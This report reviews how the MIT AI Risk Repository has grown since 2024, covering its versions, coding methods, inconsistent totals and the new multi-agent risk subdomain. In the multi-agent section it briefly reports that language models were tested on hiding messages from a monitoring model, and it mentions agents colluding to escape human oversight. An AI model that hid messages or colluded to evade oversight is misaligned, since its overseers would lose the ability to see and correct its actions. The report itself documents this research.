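# Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository since its 2024 release

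## What is the repository, and how does a new risk get into it?

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free online database of risks from artificial intelligence. Its makers copied the risks from frameworks, which are published documents that sort AI risks into categories, and labelled each one under two classification schemes of their own. The first release, in August 2024, held 777 entries from 43 frameworks, and by December 2025 the total had passed 1,700. The team calls it a "living" database, meaning that they commit to keep adding to it.

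Ten researchers built the repository. Most of them worked at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the technical and economic foundations of progress in computing, or at the University of Queensland in Australia. The others came from MIT's computer science laboratory, the Future of Life Institute, the Belgian university KU Leuven and Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems for risks. Peter Slattery led the project, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded it. A core team at FutureTech and Queensland now maintains the repository and several related datasets as the MIT AI Risk Initiative, according to the initiative's *About Us* page.

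The researchers criticized the existing literature for inconsistent vocabulary and incomplete coverage. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed account of the project, gives the example of "privacy", which some authors use when discussing models that leak sensitive training data and others use to mean freedom from government surveillance. When the team compared the 43 frameworks in Version 1 against 23 types of risk, the average framework touched on 7 types and the fullest touched on 16. At the launch, MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory, announced that even the most thorough framework overlooks about 30% of the risks. That figure refers to types of risk, since the fullest framework missed 7 of the 23. In the same announcement, Slattery worried that decision-makers "may unwittingly consult incomplete overviews" and develop shared blind spots.

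### The search behind Version 1

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus (a large index of academic literature) and seven preprint servers for documents containing a term for AI, a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and a word such as "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Together with citation searches and experts' recommendations, this yielded 17,288 unique articles.

Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and moves likely matches up the list. The team screened 7,945 records and left the remaining 9,343 unread because the program's ranking suggested that few relevant ones remained. One of four papers they already knew to be relevant was ranked several thousand places down, where they might have missed it, so they switched to a different ranking model, and the paper came up within the first two records. They then assessed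 91 documents in full and kept 43, of which 21 came from the database search, 13 from citation searches and 9 from experts.

### Two taxonomies

The team built two classifications instead of the single one it had wanted. Some frameworks sort risks by how they come about and others by the harm they do, and it could not merge the two kinds. For example, "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" does not fit in a list of categories such as privacy and misinformation. For each classification, the team started with the published framework that fit best, tried to assign entries to its categories (this is coding), revised the categories wherever entries did not fit, and repeated the process.

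The Causal Taxonomy grew out of Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 list of pathways to dangerous AI. It has three factors:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action.
- **Intent:** whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk arises before or after deployment, which the team took to mean the point at which end users, and not only developers, are using the product.

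Each factor also has a level called "Other", for entries that fit neither option clearly.

The Domain Taxonomy started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. Many entries did not fit any of these areas, mainly those on AI safety failures, security vulnerabilities, and competition or poor governance among developers and states. The revised taxonomy has seven domains. Version 1 divided them into 23 subdomains, and there have been 24 since April 2025.

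| Domain | Subdomains in Version 1 | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Exposure to toxic content |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2 | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
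| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Competitive dynamics |
| 7. AI system safety, failures, and limitations | 5 | Lack of capability or robustness |

### What the total counts

An entry is one category or subcategory of risk copied from one framework. "Privacy risks" and "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" are separate entries. The team does not merge entries that describe the same danger, so a common risk appears many times. In Version 1, 61% of the coded documents contributed at least one entry on compromise of privacy. Some of the repetition comes from three of the 43 frameworks, published by Weidinger and colleagues in 2021, 2022 and 2023, which the team describes as similar.

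The totals also include entries that the team could not use. Following the Society for Risk Analysis, the team defines an AI risk as the possibility of "an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that accompanied the launch, reports that 43 of the 777 entries did not meet this definition and another 65 gave too little information to code by cause. A later example comes from a framework that listed "governance - regulation" as a heading without explaining how regulation was a risk.

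The total therefore counts risk categories and subcategories, not separate dangers. Slattery and colleagues define the 1,725 this way in the results of their 2026 article, although their introduction calls them "1,725 distinct risks". MIT Sloan, the university's business school, also wrote of "777 different risks". The number of distinct risks must be a good deal smaller, but the total doesn't show how much smaller.

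### From suggestion to entry

New material has come in through suggestions since Version 1. The team emails authors whose documents are already in the database to ask what is missing, informally asks other experts the same question, and keeps a public suggestion form on the website. Anyone can also write to the project lead.

The next step is screening. In the preprint, Slattery and colleagues describe a round of it about every three months; the 2026 article has "biannual review cycles" instead. At least one reviewer checks each suggested document against the inclusion criteria. To get in, a document must have as its main purpose a new framework or other structured classification of AI risks, and those risks must arise across several places and industries. The reviewers turn away:

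- book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and protocols;
- documents about one country, one sector, one category of risk or one specific AI tool;
- documents that only cite or discuss other people's frameworks;
- documents about the abstract sources of risk, or about how to carry out a risk assessment;
- anything not in English, because of the cost of finding and translating it.

After registering the study's protocol, the team added the rules excluding single-category documents and documents on sources of risk or assessment methods, to keep only the most relevant material. Applying the rules takes judgement. For example, Version 2 includes a framework by Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker that covers several kinds of harm, but only to nonhuman animals. Another reviewer might have considered that a single category.

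Between May 2024 and March 2025 the team received 44 suggestions and accepted 22. From then until December 2025 they received 78 and accepted 9, so the acceptance rate fell from half to about one in nine. This may be because suggestions became less relevant as the repository became better known, or because fewer suitable frameworks were left to add.

Once a document is included, a team member copies its risks into a spreadsheet, keeping the source's names and descriptions for each category and subcategory and recording the title, author, year and page number. Each risk is then coded against both taxonomies. The public spreadsheet also lists every document included or excluded, so people who suggested a document can check whether it was included.

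Coders give each entry one level per causal factor and one place in the Domain Taxonomy, so they have to choose when a risk fits more than one. The team's example is AI-generated disinformation, which fits both "Misinformation" and "Malicious actors and misuse" and must go under whichever is more relevant. Going by the subdomain definitions, a deliberate campaign belongs under "Malicious actors and misuse", since subdomain 3.1 covers falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently and subdomain 4.1 has disinformation in its name. Someone who filters the database for "Misinformation" alone will probably miss entries about such campaigns.

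For causes, by contrast, the coder marks a risk's timing "Other" if it arises both before and after deployment, rather than choosing the better fit. The preprint's example is the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models require. Coders also use "Other" when the source doesn't specify a time, so the 24% of Version 1 entries with that label include both kinds. A reader looking for risks that arise before deployment has to search that group as well as the 10% marked pre-deployment.

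### Suggestions in place of a search

The April 2024 search had a fixed date, a published search string and a named list of databases, so anyone can run it again and check the results. The 31 frameworks added between Version 1 and December 2025 all came through recommendations, which have no such defined limits. If nobody in touch with the team has read a framework, and its authors have never heard of the repository, it won't appear in the repository or in the record of exclusions. Asking researchers whose documents are already included to suggest others probably also favours work close to their own.

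Suggestions can also be slow, even for well-known documents. In 2023 the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI for that year's AI Safety Summit. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists it among the new frameworks, about two years after it came out.

Still, the systematic search had limits. It supplied fewer than half of the documents in Version 1, which lacked a review of the safety literature on artificial general intelligence that had been available as a preprint since 2018. Version 2 added that review. People who know the field are also more likely than a search of an academic index to find government and industry reports, such as the generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Version 2 also added. The case for repeating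 the search is that nobody knows how much the suggestions have missed, and a new search would give some estimate.

### A single coder

For Version 1, one author extracted each entry and a different author coded it. From Version 2 on, "a single author conducts both data extraction and coding", according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). If that author misreads a passage during extraction, the error carries over into the classification, and any personal habit in applying the categories will affect a whole batch of new entries. Slattery and colleagues had already acknowledged the potential for "errors and subjective bias" in the Version 1 process, and the newer process has fewer checks.

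The size of the problem is unknown because the team has published no figure for agreement on the coding. They did measure agreement when choosing documents for Version 1. Two reviewers independently reached the same decision on 21 of 23 trial records and agreed on every full text they both read. Slattery and colleagues write that duplicate extraction and coding would reduce the risk of error, and that they have not formally studied whether independent users would sort new risks the same way.

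The team's main safeguard is to code by the source's wording, not by what its author may have meant. This leaves the coder less room for interpretation, but it carries the source's loose phrasing into the data. In the preprint's example, authors who write about bias often hold developers responsible for it, but their sentences begin "the model generates", so the coder enters AI as the cause. In Version 1, 51% of the coded entries named AI as the cause and 34% named humans, a comparison that MIT CSAIL repeated in the launch announcement. Some of that gap must come from how the sources phrase their sentences. The team also warns that including a risk does not mean endorsing how its source framed it.

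When an entry is unclear, the coder flags it and the core team settles it together. This process misses mistakes that the coder doesn't notice, so the team relies on outside readers to catch them. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page, the database links each entry to its source, with quotations and page numbers, and anyone may copy all of it. Readers can therefore compare the coding with the original passage and report errors through the feedback form. The team makes an unusual amount of material public, and this allows a real check, but only on the entries that someone outside the team looks up.

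## What did each new version add, and how regular have the updates been?

The team has released four versions of the repository. The release dates and announced additions below come from a list the MIT AI Risk Initiative published with Version 4. The totals come from the team's papers and update pages.

| Version | Released | Frameworks added | Frameworks in total | Entries added, as announced | Entries in total |
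|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | about 770 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | about 300 | over 1,000 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | about 600 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | about 200 | 1,725 |

The framework counts add up, but two of the original 43 documents contribute nothing to the results because the team found no distinct, codable risk categories in them. By Version 3, the analysis therefore drew on 63 frameworks.

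### The frameworks in each release

Version 2 added policy documents. Seven of its 13 new frameworks came from government bodies, policy institutes or an international panel of experts. The generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists risks relevant to generative AI and proposes actions against them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from a national committee on cybersecurity standards, separates risks inherent in AI from risks that arise when people apply it. Yi Zeng and colleagues compiled another framework, AIR 2024, from regulations in the US, the EU and China and the policies of 16 leading AI developers. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, AIR 2024 has more than 300 categories. Version 2 added only about 300 entries in total, so the team must have copied only part of AIR 2024.

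Version 3 added nine frameworks, including the International AI Safety Report 2025. Version 2 already had the interim edition of that report, and both editions count towards the total. The nine also included IBM's catalogue of risks, a taxonomy of ways people misuse generative AI by researchers led by Nahema Marchal at Google DeepMind, and a framework on systemic risks led by Risto Uuk, one of the repository's ten authors. A report on interacting AI systems by Lewis Hammond and colleagues prompted the new multi-agent subdomain.

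These later frameworks define risk somewhat more often. Slattery and colleagues found an explicit definition of risk in only eight of the 65 documents in Version 3. Five are among the 22 documents added after Version 1, and three are among the original 43. Most of the eight definitions combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The team's own definition, the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence, does not measure how large a risk is.

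Version 4 drew more on recorded harm. Li and colleagues built their taxonomy from 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and two researchers at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, built theirs from 135 incidents involving chatbots. Another framework covers robots and other embodied AI systems, and another covers AI agents that run scientific experiments. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, contributed a risk management framework for general-purpose AI with four types of risk (misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic).

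Five of the nine frameworks added in Version 4 were older work from 2023 or 2024. One is the UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, whose annex on future risks had entered the repository a year earlier, in Version 2. The repository's growth partly reflects the team catching up with older literature, so the number of entries added in a year is a poor measure of how many new risks researchers described that year.

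### Totals that do not match

The announced additions sum to about 1,870 entries, but the published total is 1,725. Rounding can explain the difference up to Version 3. The team announced about 300 new entries and then about 600, but the total rose by 835, from 777 to 1,612. If both announcements were rounded to the nearest hundred, Version 2 had between 1,027 and 1,062 entries.

The Version 4 announcement reports about 200 new categories, but the total rose by only 113. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, and neither the announcement nor the abstract of the 2026 article by Slattery and colleagues explains it.

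The number 87 does appear in the paper on Version 3, where Slattery and colleagues divide the 1,612 entries into three groups:

- 1,390 entries (86%) that they could code by cause;
- 135 entries that gave too little information about who or what causes the risk, whether it is intended, or when it arises;
- 87 entries that they discarded because these did not meet their definition of a risk.

If the team removed the 87 discarded entries and then added 200, the new total would be exactly 1,725. That would mean Version 4's total was counted differently from the earlier ones. However, "about 200" is a rounded figure and the team has not mentioned removing any entries, so the match may be a coincidence.

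In both Version 1 and Version 3, about 5% of entries did not meet the definition and about 8% were too vague to code by cause. The team could classify slightly more Version 3 entries by type of harm (1,409) than by cause, presumably because some sources name a harm without explaining what causes it.

### Why old totals still circulate

On 10 April 2025 the team updated the text of its preprint to describe Version 3 but left the abstract unchanged. The abstract still gives the 777 risks from 43 taxonomies that Slattery and colleagues reported in August 2024, while the text reports 1,612 entries from 65 documents. Anyone who cites the abstract's figures will be using numbers two versions behind the text and three behind the database.

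The project's website has also mixed figures from different versions. The Version 4 announcement opens with over 1,700 entries and nine new frameworks, but ends with a standard description of the repository that gives "over 1,600 risks extracted from 65 published frameworks". In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's home page still listed 1,700+ risks from 65 frameworks, which combines the Version 4 entry count with the Version 3 framework count. The repository's own page had the correct number of frameworks, 74, at the time.

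Outside summaries have added to the confusion. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon on the April 2025 update, lists "22 new AI risk frameworks", but that is the number added since Version 1, and 13 of them had been in the database since December 2024. The note also calls the 1,612 entries "unique", although the repository's team does not merge entries that describe the same risk.

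### How the results changed between Versions 1 and 3

In Version 1, AI was the stated cause of risk in 51% of the coded entries, and humans in 34%. By Version 3, the shares were 41% and 39%. In 2024 the team described most risks as "presented as caused by AI systems rather than humans". In 2025 it reported that the literature attributed them about equally to both.

The database still contains the Version 1 entries, so the published percentages also imply a split for the entries added later. The figures below assume that the team did not recode the older entries, and rounding may put them off by a percentage point or two.

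| Stated cause | Version 1 (669 coded entries) | Version 3 (1,390 coded entries) | Implied for the 721 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| Human | 34% | 39% | 44% |
| Other or ambiguous | 15% | 20% | 25% |

Humans are a more common cause than AI among the added entries. The documents added in Version 2 were often written for regulators, and such documents tend to describe risks in terms of what companies, governments and criminals do. Most of the added documents had been available before the first release, so the difference doesn't mean that AI systems became less dangerous between August 2024 and April 2025, or that experts changed their minds.

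The change in coding procedure could also have contributed. From Version 2 on, a single author has both extracted and coded the new entries. If that person was more likely to name humans as the cause, or to choose "Other" when the wording was unclear, the shares would have moved in the same direction. The team could tell the two explanations apart by having a second person code a sample of the later entries.

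#### Do a few long frameworks drive the shift?

These percentages weight every entry equally, so a framework with 100 categories counts ten times as much as one with 10. The frameworks in Version 1 averaged 18 entries each. The nine added in Version 3 must have averaged more than 60, and together they supplied about a third of the database.

A single one-sided document probably did not cause the whole shift. If the other added entries had split as in Version 1, documents that never name AI as the cause would have had to supply about 270 entries. Marchal's taxonomy of misuse is the only one of the 22 added frameworks with no AI-caused entries, and it probably has far fewer than 270 entries. All but one of the 22 contain at least one human-caused entry. Several long frameworks that lean towards human causes could still account for much of the change.

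AI's two-point lead over humans as the cause of risk in Version 3 depends on one subdomain, multi-agent risks. The subdomain has about 46 entries from three documents, and Hammond's report probably supplied most of them. Around 70% of these entries name AI as the cause and 7% name humans. Without them, AI and humans would each account for about 40% of the database. The lead is therefore too fragile to support any claim about the prevailing view in the literature. A full test would be to count the entries from each framework in the public spreadsheet, remove the frameworks with the most entries and recalculate the shares.

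The distribution across domains has the same weakness. Misinformation's share of entries fell from 7% to 4% even though the number of entries on it rose slightly, from roughly 50 to roughly 60, because the database doubled in size. The share of documents that mention misinformation also rose slightly, from 44% to 46%. This share is a better measure of how widely researchers discuss a risk, because each document counts once however long it is.

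#### Coverage stayed at about a third

The average framework covered about a third of the 24 subdomains in both versions. In the 2025 paper's table of frameworks and subdomains, the original documents cover an average of 7.8 subdomains and the 22 later ones nearly 10, for a combined average of about 8.5, or 35%. (Slattery and colleagues give 8, which they call the average in one place and the median in another.) The combined average still supports the team's original argument for the repository, that any one framework leaves out most types of risk.

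The broadest framework is a list of risk sources for general-purpose AI by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues, which was added in Version 3. It covers 19 of 24 subdomains, or 79%, according to the detailed table. In the 2025 summary, Slattery and colleagues also give the widest coverage as 19 of 24, but they misstate the percentage as 70% and credit Iason Gabriel and colleagues. The 70% and Gabriel's name are left over from the 2024 summary, where they correctly described a document that covered 16 of 23 subdomains.

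Even 19 appears to be one too few. The table marks the Gipiškis framework under 20 subdomains, but the table's row totals leave out the new multi-agent column. Hammond's report is marked only in that column, so its total is zero. With the column included, the widest coverage is 20 of 24 subdomains, or 83%. These slips do not change the general finding, but they suggest the team updated the paper by hand and did not recheck every number.

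### Planned and actual releases

At the end of December 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative said it intended to share an update each quarter in 2025, with new frameworks and any changes to the definitions of risks. Its stretch goal was a major update that might add or remove categories.

The team released two more versions in 2025, half the number it had planned. Version 3 came out in April, a little over three months after Version 2, which was close to the intended pace. It added the multi-agent subdomain, which partly met the team's stretch goal. Version 4 came out nearly eight months later, in December, so a framework accepted in May would have had to wait until then to appear in a numbered version.

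The team said it intended to update the database quarterly, but didn't promise to. Two updates in a year is a respectable rate for a free database maintained by a small group, though it makes the team's usual description, "regularly updated", rather generous. Releases have come about three to eight months apart, so users can't rely on a fixed schedule to know whether the database is current.

The main publication since Version 4 is a journal article by Slattery and colleagues from March 2026. MIT FutureTech's page for the article lists the journal as "ScienceDirect", which is Elsevier's website for thousands of journals. However, the article's identifier contains the serial number of *Patterns* (2666-3899), a data science journal from Cell Press. The article updates the published totals to 1,725 entries and 74 frameworks, which match Version 4. It is not a new release, but it gives researchers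 a paper whose abstract matches the database.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's site index listed no Version 5 as of August 2026. The newest repository release it listed was from December 2025, eight months earlier, so the gap was already about as long as the longest previous one. The team wrote the index for AI assistants and asks them to check the linked pages before giving exact counts, though this helps less when those pages disagree.

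In the 2025 paper, Slattery and colleagues say they screen suggested documents about every three months, so at least two rounds should have taken place between December and August. A round need not lead to a release, since the team may find nothing to add or may save new frameworks for a larger update. The team was still working on related datasets. In April 2026 it updated its collection of AI laws and policies, and by November its separate database of ways to reduce AI risks had grown to more than 2,200 entries from 47 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page. This work may have taken time away from the repository, though the team has not given a reason for the gap.

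## Why was a multi-agent subdomain added, and what else changed in the classification?

In April 2025 the team added a 24th subdomain for risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other. Its main source was *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues published two months earlier. The team has not added or removed any other subdomain since the first release, although some names, definitions and numbers now differ between its papers and its website.

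### How the team revises the Domain Taxonomy

The team uses best-fit framework synthesis, which means coding entries against an existing scheme and amending the scheme where entries don't fit. They group the leftover entries by theme, then reword a category, add one or change the structure to fit them in. Slattery and colleagues chose this method because it is quicker than building categories from scratch, but they acknowledge that the starting scheme becomes a "lens" that affects how they see every later entry.

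The classification started from Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, which divided six areas into 20 subcategories. None of them covered interactions between AI systems. Alexander Saeri, a co-author of the repository, coded the 777 entries of Version 1 in three rounds, and the team amended the scheme after each round.

| Stage | Entries coded | Main changes | Domains | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
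| Starting scheme | – | – | 6 | 20 |
| Round 1 | 100 | New domain for technical and safety failures; new subdomains for AI races and governance failure | 7 | 24 |
| Round 2 | 100 more | Wording widened beyond language models; lethal autonomous weapons removed | 7 | 22 |
| Round 3 | The other 577 | Dangerous capabilities separated from misaligned goals; definitions written | 7 | 23 |

Appendix A of the 2025 paper records these rounds, with some gaps. For example, it lists AI welfare as a round 2 addition, but the round 1 scheme already had a subdomain called "AI sentience and rights". It also doesn't explain why the team removed lethal autonomous weapons. Elsewhere, Slattery and colleagues write that they mostly treat these weapons as misuse, because humans decide to use them.

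### What the new subdomain covers

Subdomain 7.6 covers risks from interactions between AI systems. In their short definition, Slattery and colleagues give two sources of these risks. The systems' incentives can lead to conflict or collusion. The structure of the group can also let one failure set off others, favour systems that behave badly, open new routes for attackers and leave the systems without the information or trust they need to cooperate.

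The paper's longer description follows Hammond and colleagues, 44 researchers from universities, AI companies and non-profits. They describe three ways a group of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The repository's short definition leaves out miscoordination, so a coder who reads only that definition might classify miscoordination failures elsewhere.

#### Miscoordination

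Miscoordination happens when systems have the same goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, that had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy on the US convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described each road scene to the two copies, which then chose what to do. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without this training.

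Slattery and colleagues repeat the 77.5% figure but leave out the 5% and the number of simulations. The high failure rate is not very surprising, since the researchers had trained the models to move to opposite sides and the two had no earlier encounters in which to agree on a side. The experiment shows that two rules can each work well alone and still fail together, but it doesn't measure how often real self-driving cars would block an ambulance. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other, but they think more capable systems might make conflict and collusion worse.

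#### Conflict

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for cases where systems with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. This includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing. One of their examples is GovSim, in which Piatti and colleagues tested how well 15 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Overuse can spread because agents often respond to one that takes too much by taking more.

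#### Collusion

Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using automatic pricing software. Assad and colleagues found that this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with competition. The programs probably learned to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. They were much simpler than current AI agents.

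Language models may also be able to collude in secret. Motwani and colleagues asked models to hide messages in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model tried to detect them. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5.

#### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** one system knows something that another doesn't, and may have a reason to hide it.
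- **Network effects:** a small change or error spreads through connected systems and changes how the whole group behaves.
- **Selection pressures:** training, or competition for users, favours systems that behave badly.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** systems keep reacting to each other. In 2011, for example, two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million.
- **Commitment and trust:** systems can't make believable promises, or they use commitments to threaten others.
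- **Emergent agency:** a group develops goals or abilities that none of its members has alone.
- **Multi-agent security:** connections between systems create new weaknesses for attackers to use.

Several factors can contribute to one failure. A conflict might begin because one side lacks information, escalate through a feedback loop, and continue because neither side trusts the other. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the report on its *New Report* page, it acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Many of the risks in the report were therefore predictions, unlike the petrol price example.

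### Three source documents

In April 2025, subdomain 7.6 held 3% of the repository's entries and appeared in 5% of its documents. The 5% comes to three documents, which Slattery and colleagues mark in their table of frameworks and subdomains:

- Hammond's report;
- the list of risk sources for general-purpose AI by Gipiškis and colleagues;
- the framework on systemic risks led by Uuk.

All three entered the repository in Version 3. When discussing gaps in the literature, Slattery and colleagues mention only Hammond's report as covering multi-agent risks.

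The table marks no older document under 7.6. Perhaps none of them covers the subject, or perhaps the team didn't recheck them after creating the subdomain, in which case the true share could be higher than 5%. Two older documents, by Gabriel and by McLean, discuss AI agents and would be good places to check. Version 4 added another likely source, a research agenda by Anwar and colleagues that, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, includes safety failures among multiple agents.

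Appendix A ends with the 23 subdomains of the original taxonomy and doesn't mention the 24th. The team presumably used the same method to add it, but the appendix doesn't list the entries that didn't fit or any alternatives the team considered, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the team could have amended an existing subdomain instead.

### Does it need its own subdomain?

The best reason for a separate subdomain is that systems that are safe individually can be dangerous together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". That report is about agents controlled by a single organisation, where one might expect the fewest problems, but it still warns of cascading errors and coordination failures. When agents work for different people, they can also come into conflict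 because their owners want different things, even if each agent does exactly what its owner wants.

The older subdomains don't clearly cover such cases. Misalignment (7.1) and lack of capability (7.3) are about a system that has the wrong goals or performs badly, but both models in the driving experiment behaved as they had been trained to.

The argument against adding subdomain 7.6 is that much of it overlaps with other subdomains. Its definition includes new security vulnerabilities, but AI security already has its own subdomain (2.2). Agents that collude to escape human oversight could also go under 7.1. Competitive dynamics (6.4) covers races between AI developers or states, which may be hard to separate from competition between their agents. Each entry can have only one place in the Domain Taxonomy, so a security team that filters for 2.2 will miss an attack that spreads between agents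 if the coder chose 7.6.

Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. By this rule, a flaw that lets an attacker take over one agent belongs under security, and an attack that spreads from agent to agent belongs under subdomain 7.6. The repository's definition would be clearer if it included this rule.

The causal coding gives some evidence that the entries in 7.6 are different. The percentages below come from the 2025 paper and leave out entries coded as "Other".

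| Subdomain | Caused by AI | Caused by humans | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 70% | 7% | 28% | 46% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 72% | 9% | 50% | 13% |
| 2.2 AI system security | 6% | 77% | 73% | 15% |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 11% | 68% | 42% | 42% |

Security and competition entries mostly list humans as the cause, while multi-agent entries mostly list AI. Misalignment entries also list AI, but they more often describe the harm as intentional. We would expect these differences if the multi-agent subdomain (7.6) covered a distinct kind of risk. However, most of its entries probably come from one report by Hammond and colleagues, so the figures may mainly reflect that report's wording.

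#### The precedent of AI welfare

The team has created a subdomain with few entries before. AI welfare and rights, which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, has been in the taxonomy since Version 1 with under 1% of entries. At first, those entries all came from one document, a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues. Uuk's framework became the second source in April 2025. The published percentages within this subdomain are all thirds, so it may have had only three entries by then.

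Slattery and colleagues justified including AI welfare by its subject matter, reasoning that "safety" could mean protecting AI systems from humans as well as humans from AI systems. Multi-agent risks have a stronger case by number of entries, with about 46 compared with perhaps three for AI welfare, though they come from only one more document. If the team accepts AI welfare as a subdomain, it would be inconsistent to reject multi-agent risks for having too few sources.

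A nearly empty category is also useful because it shows what the literature leaves out. Slattery and colleagues list both subjects as relatively underexplored. Without subdomain 7.6, the table would not show that 60 of the 63 coded frameworks have no entry there.

The addition also lowered the coverage scores of older frameworks. The framework by Gabriel and colleagues still covers 16 subdomains, but its score has fallen from 70% to 67%. A fair comparison of coverage between versions therefore uses the number of subdomains, or percentages recalculated with the same list.

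### Differences in wording and numbering

The 2025 paper adds subdomain 7.6 but otherwise keeps the 2024 paper's subdomains in the same order. The website lists the same 24 subdomains as the 2025 paper, but two of them have swapped places.

| Subdomain | Number in both papers | Number on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 4.3 | 4.2 |

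This could mislead someone who combines data by subdomain number. In the 2025 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, which 57% of documents cover. On the website, 4.2 is fraud, so a reader who looked up the number there would conclude that 57% of documents cover fraud, when the correct figure is 40%. If a researcher merged a dataset that follows the paper with one that follows the website, malware and chemical weapons would end up in the same group as phone scams. The mistake might not show in the totals, because the two subdomains each held about 5% of the entries in Version 3.

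Matching by name is safer but also imperfect. The papers use "weapon development" where the website uses "weapons development", and there are small differences in punctuation, so a program that looks for identical text will leave some rows unmatched, though these are easy to notice. Before merging, users should check which order their copy of the spreadsheet follows.

Most of the other differences are minor. For example, domain 4 is "Malicious actors & misuse" in the papers and "Malicious Actors" on the website. But the meaning of misalignment (7.1) has changed. In both papers, misaligned behaviour may lead an AI system to use dangerous capabilities such as deception. On the website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reverses the cause and effect, so that misaligned behaviour "may result from" the use of those capabilities. The papers' version makes more sense, since a system would normally deceive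 people because it had a goal they opposed. The website's wording may just be an editing mistake, but it could affect how a coder chooses between 7.1 and the neighbouring subdomain on dangerous capabilities.

### The Causal Taxonomy and the planned major revision

The Causal Taxonomy has kept the same factors and levels since the first release. The team revised it before publication, again in three rounds. Coders found the label "cause" too broad and replaced it with "actor". A reviewer then objected that AI can be a tool as well as an agent, and that a tool, such as a gun someone fires, is not an actor. The team settled on "entity".

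The scheme doesn't fit multi-agent risks well. The level for AI refers to a decision or action by "an AI system", but a cascade can involve many systems, none of which is clearly responsible. Coders labelled 24% of the entries in 7.6 as "Other" for entity, slightly more than 20% for the whole database. A separate level for groups of systems would let users distinguish these risks from the failure of a single system.

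In 2025 the team added one subdomain, which fell short of its stretch goal of a major update. It did not remove or merge any subdomains, and the seven domains are the same as in 2024. In December 2025 the MIT AI Risk Initiative announced new frameworks and entries for Version 4, but no changes to either taxonomy.

Slattery and colleagues suggest several improvements that a larger revision could make. The database doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, information that one expert reviewer considered highly relevant to policy. It also doesn't show how risks affect each other, and it doesn't separate the sources of harm, such as a poorly trained model, from the harm itself. They also suggest replacing the two timing categories, before and after deployment, with several stages.

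## How have the website and the ways of using the data changed?

When the repository opened in August 2024, its team provided a website and a spreadsheet that anyone could copy. The site now covers several related datasets, and in April 2026 the team released a separate tool for exploring them together. The data is under a CC BY 4.0 licence, so anyone can reuse and adapt it, even commercially, if they credit the source.

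The MIT AI Risk Initiative now offers copies of the database on Google Sheets and OneDrive, a video walkthrough on YouTube, and previews embedded in the repository's web page. Visitors can type a cause such as "pre-deployment" into one preview, or a type of risk such as "fraud" into another, and see matching entries without downloading anything. They still need the full database for more detailed filtering. These features are undated, but the page's current text must be from December 2025 or later because it gives a total of 74 frameworks.

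The site also has a file for AI assistants that lists the right page for each kind of question. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asks assistants to check counts before quoting them, to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks, and to keep suggested safety measures separate from evidence that those measures work. The file links to the expert survey of June 2026, so the current version probably dates from then or later.

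### The linked datasets

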